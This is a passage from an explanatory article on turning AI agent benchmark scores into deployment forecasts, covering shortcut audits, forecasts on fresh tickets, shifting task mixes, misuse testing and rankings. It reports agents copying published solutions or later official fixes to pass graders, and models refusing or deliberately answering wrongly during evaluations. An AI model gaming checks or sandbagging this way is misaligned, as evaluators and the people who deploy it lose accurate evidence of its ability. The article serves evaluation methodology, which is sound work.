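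For each run, their audit establishes whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An agent may open a file with the answers and not use them, in which case its score doesn't mislead anyone. To measure the effect on a score, they calculate

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it).

They audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI, they judged that 67.0% of the 494 passing runs had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In a smaller comparison, scores averaged 0.850 with this shortcut and 0.403 without it, so *G* was about 0.45.

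The rates varied widely, and five sets of tasks had no misleading runs. But four of those five are internal test sets, which outsiders can't easily check, and three of the researchers work at Tencent, an AI developer. For several other benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

The language model that judged the runs also makes mistakes. In a check against human labels, it found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Evaluators can correct for such mistakes as they can for faulty tests, by having people check some of the runs the model flagged and some it didn't.

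Whether a shortcut makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used to show. If an agent answers a question by finding the right paper, that serves a chemist who wants an answer from the literature, but it is poor evidence that the agent could solve a problem nobody has published on.

In the company's test, an agent might copy the official fix from the project's later history, as some models did on SWE-Bench Pro. Expert grading wouldn't catch this, so the company should also read the transcripts of some accepted patches. If it reads 30 and finds no copying, as many as about 10% of all accepted patches could still be copies. If 10% were copies and the agent would have failed those tickets without copying, the estimate would fall from 40% to 36%.

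A good first step is to examine unexpected results. Zhu and colleagues point out that if an agent consistently fails easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on difficult ones, it may have found a shortcut.

### From a success rate to a decision

With a success rate of 40%, trying the agent first takes an average of 30 + 0.6 × 120 = 102 minutes per ticket, which saves 18 minutes. If the company had relied on the 70% from the tests, it would have expected an average of 66 minutes and a saving of 54. Either saving is a reason to use the agent, but if the company planned its staffing around the test score, it would expect three times the real saving.

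The result also holds under pessimistic assumptions. If the agent's true success rate on tickets with tests is 33% and it fails on all the others, it succeeds on about 26% of all tickets, just above the 25% threshold.

Serious mistakes could change the decision, though. Suppose 2% of the accepted patches contain a hidden fault that takes 40 hours to fix. Fixing these faults takes an average of 0.4 × 0.02 × 2,400 minutes, or about 19 minutes per ticket, which cancels the whole saving. The review of 150 patches can't rule this out, because the reviewers failed to notice these faults. Developers' own patches contain hidden faults too, so the company should count only the extra repair time that results from using the agent's patches. To estimate that time, it has to follow the merged patches for some months.

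### Testing the forecast on fresh work

Everything so far relies on last year's tickets. A stronger test is to write down a forecast for tickets that haven't arrived yet. The company could run the agent on the next 100 tickets with tests and have reviewers grade every patch. It should forecast that the reviewers will accept between 28 and 52 patches, a range that allows for the uncertainty in the 40% and for chance in the new sample.

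If the reviewers accept only 22, part of the argument is wrong, and the test results can help locate the error. If about 70 of the new patches pass the tests, the reviewers are rejecting more of the passing patches than before. If only 40 pass, the new tickets are probably harder, or the agent did well on the old ones for a reason that no longer applies.

Memorised solutions are one such reason. One way to detect them, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after the end of its training data. A drop on the newer tasks isn't proof of memorisation, because those tasks may be harder.

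Even a successful forecast needs to be rechecked periodically. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, the agent, the software around it or the grader, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. The company might repeat its review every six months, or sooner if it changes the model or starts using the agent for another kind of work.

### When the work changes

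One objection to this procedure is that people change what they ask for as a system improves, so the deployment distribution keeps moving. Suppose the staff give the agent 80 easy tasks and ten hard ones, and it succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 84%. If a new version succeeds on 60% of the hard tasks, and the staff respond by handing over all 200 tasks, half of them hard, the overall rate falls to 75% even though the agent has improved.

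An expiry date limits how long the company relies on an outdated figure. Reporting success separately for each type of task lets the company reweight the results when the mix of tasks changes. Neither helps with types of task that nobody gave to earlier versions.

Representativeness is even harder to argue for new uses, which have no logs or tickets to sample. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says evaluators can safely conclude from a high score that a model will do well on similar tasks, but should be careful about concluding more. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replies that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected a system that could answer GPQA's graduate-level science questions to have a much larger effect on the economy than such systems did.

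Burnham notes that coding agents have proved useful for many tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmarks, though developers may have trained them on more kinds of work than outsiders can see. So wider generalisation does happen, but an evaluator can't assume it for a particular new use. Ratings of a task's demands, such as ADeLe's, can support a rough forecast, but a small trial is usually better. For example, a care home that wants an agent to plan staff rotas could have it plan ten past weeks and ask the manager which plans would have worked.

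### When the average is the wrong measure

Evaluators of dangerous abilities usually need to know the most that a system could do for someone determined to misuse it. Suppose an agent succeeds at some harmful task in one attempt out of 200 on average. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but an evaluator who makes only 100 will probably see no successes.

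A representative sample of ordinary use is therefore the wrong evidence that a system is safe from misuse. Evaluators should look for the tools, instructions and number of attempts that give the best result. They also have to read the transcripts of failures. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which models refused tasks or deliberately answered wrongly, and both lower a score just as a lack of ability would.

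Evaluators can't test every attacker, so they still need an explicit claim. They might claim that nobody with a given budget, level of skill and set of tools could complete the task. A novice's failure would not support that claim if a trained biologist could also get the tools.

Ordinary deployments have worst cases too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent's small syntax error and its deletion of a project branch each count as one failure. To find rare but serious failures, evaluators should search for them instead of sampling at random. Asgari and colleagues had a language model choose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that looked hardest. GPT-5.2 Codex failed on 53.0% of these, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. The selected tasks are useful for studying failures, but they would make the agent's overall failure rate look almost twice as high as it is. An evaluator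 who needs both an average and a list of serious failures should use a separate sample for each.

### Rankings and trends

Some benchmark users don't need a forecast. Adamczewski expects people to keep using benchmarks despite their flaws, because they want a quick way to see which new model is better. A company choosing between two agents may not mind if both scores are 30 points too high.

This defence works if the gap between the benchmark and real work is similar for both systems. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gaps for the two agents. Then

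*d*₁ − *d*₂ = (*b*₁ − *b*₂) − (*g*₁ − *g*₂).

Suppose two agents score 70% and 62% on a benchmark. If both do 30 points worse in real use, their success rates are 40% and 32%, and the ranking holds. If the first drops 30 points and the second drops 20, the rates are 40% and 42%, and the ranking reverses. A benchmark that doesn't represent the work can therefore still identify the better agent when the difference in scores is larger than any likely difference between the drops.

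Rankings of agents with similar scores need more care. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found inadequate tests had made 24% of the top 50 places on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard wrong. That research changed only the grading, so a different mix of tasks could reorder the models further. The company could test the ranking directly by having its reviewers grade both agents' patches for the same 100 tickets.

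Similarly, a rising benchmark score shows equal progress in real use only if the gap between benchmark and real-world performance stays about the same over time. The gap may grow if developers train each new model on more tasks like those in the benchmark. Evaluators therefore have to measure it again for newer models, using the same kind of work and the same grading standard.
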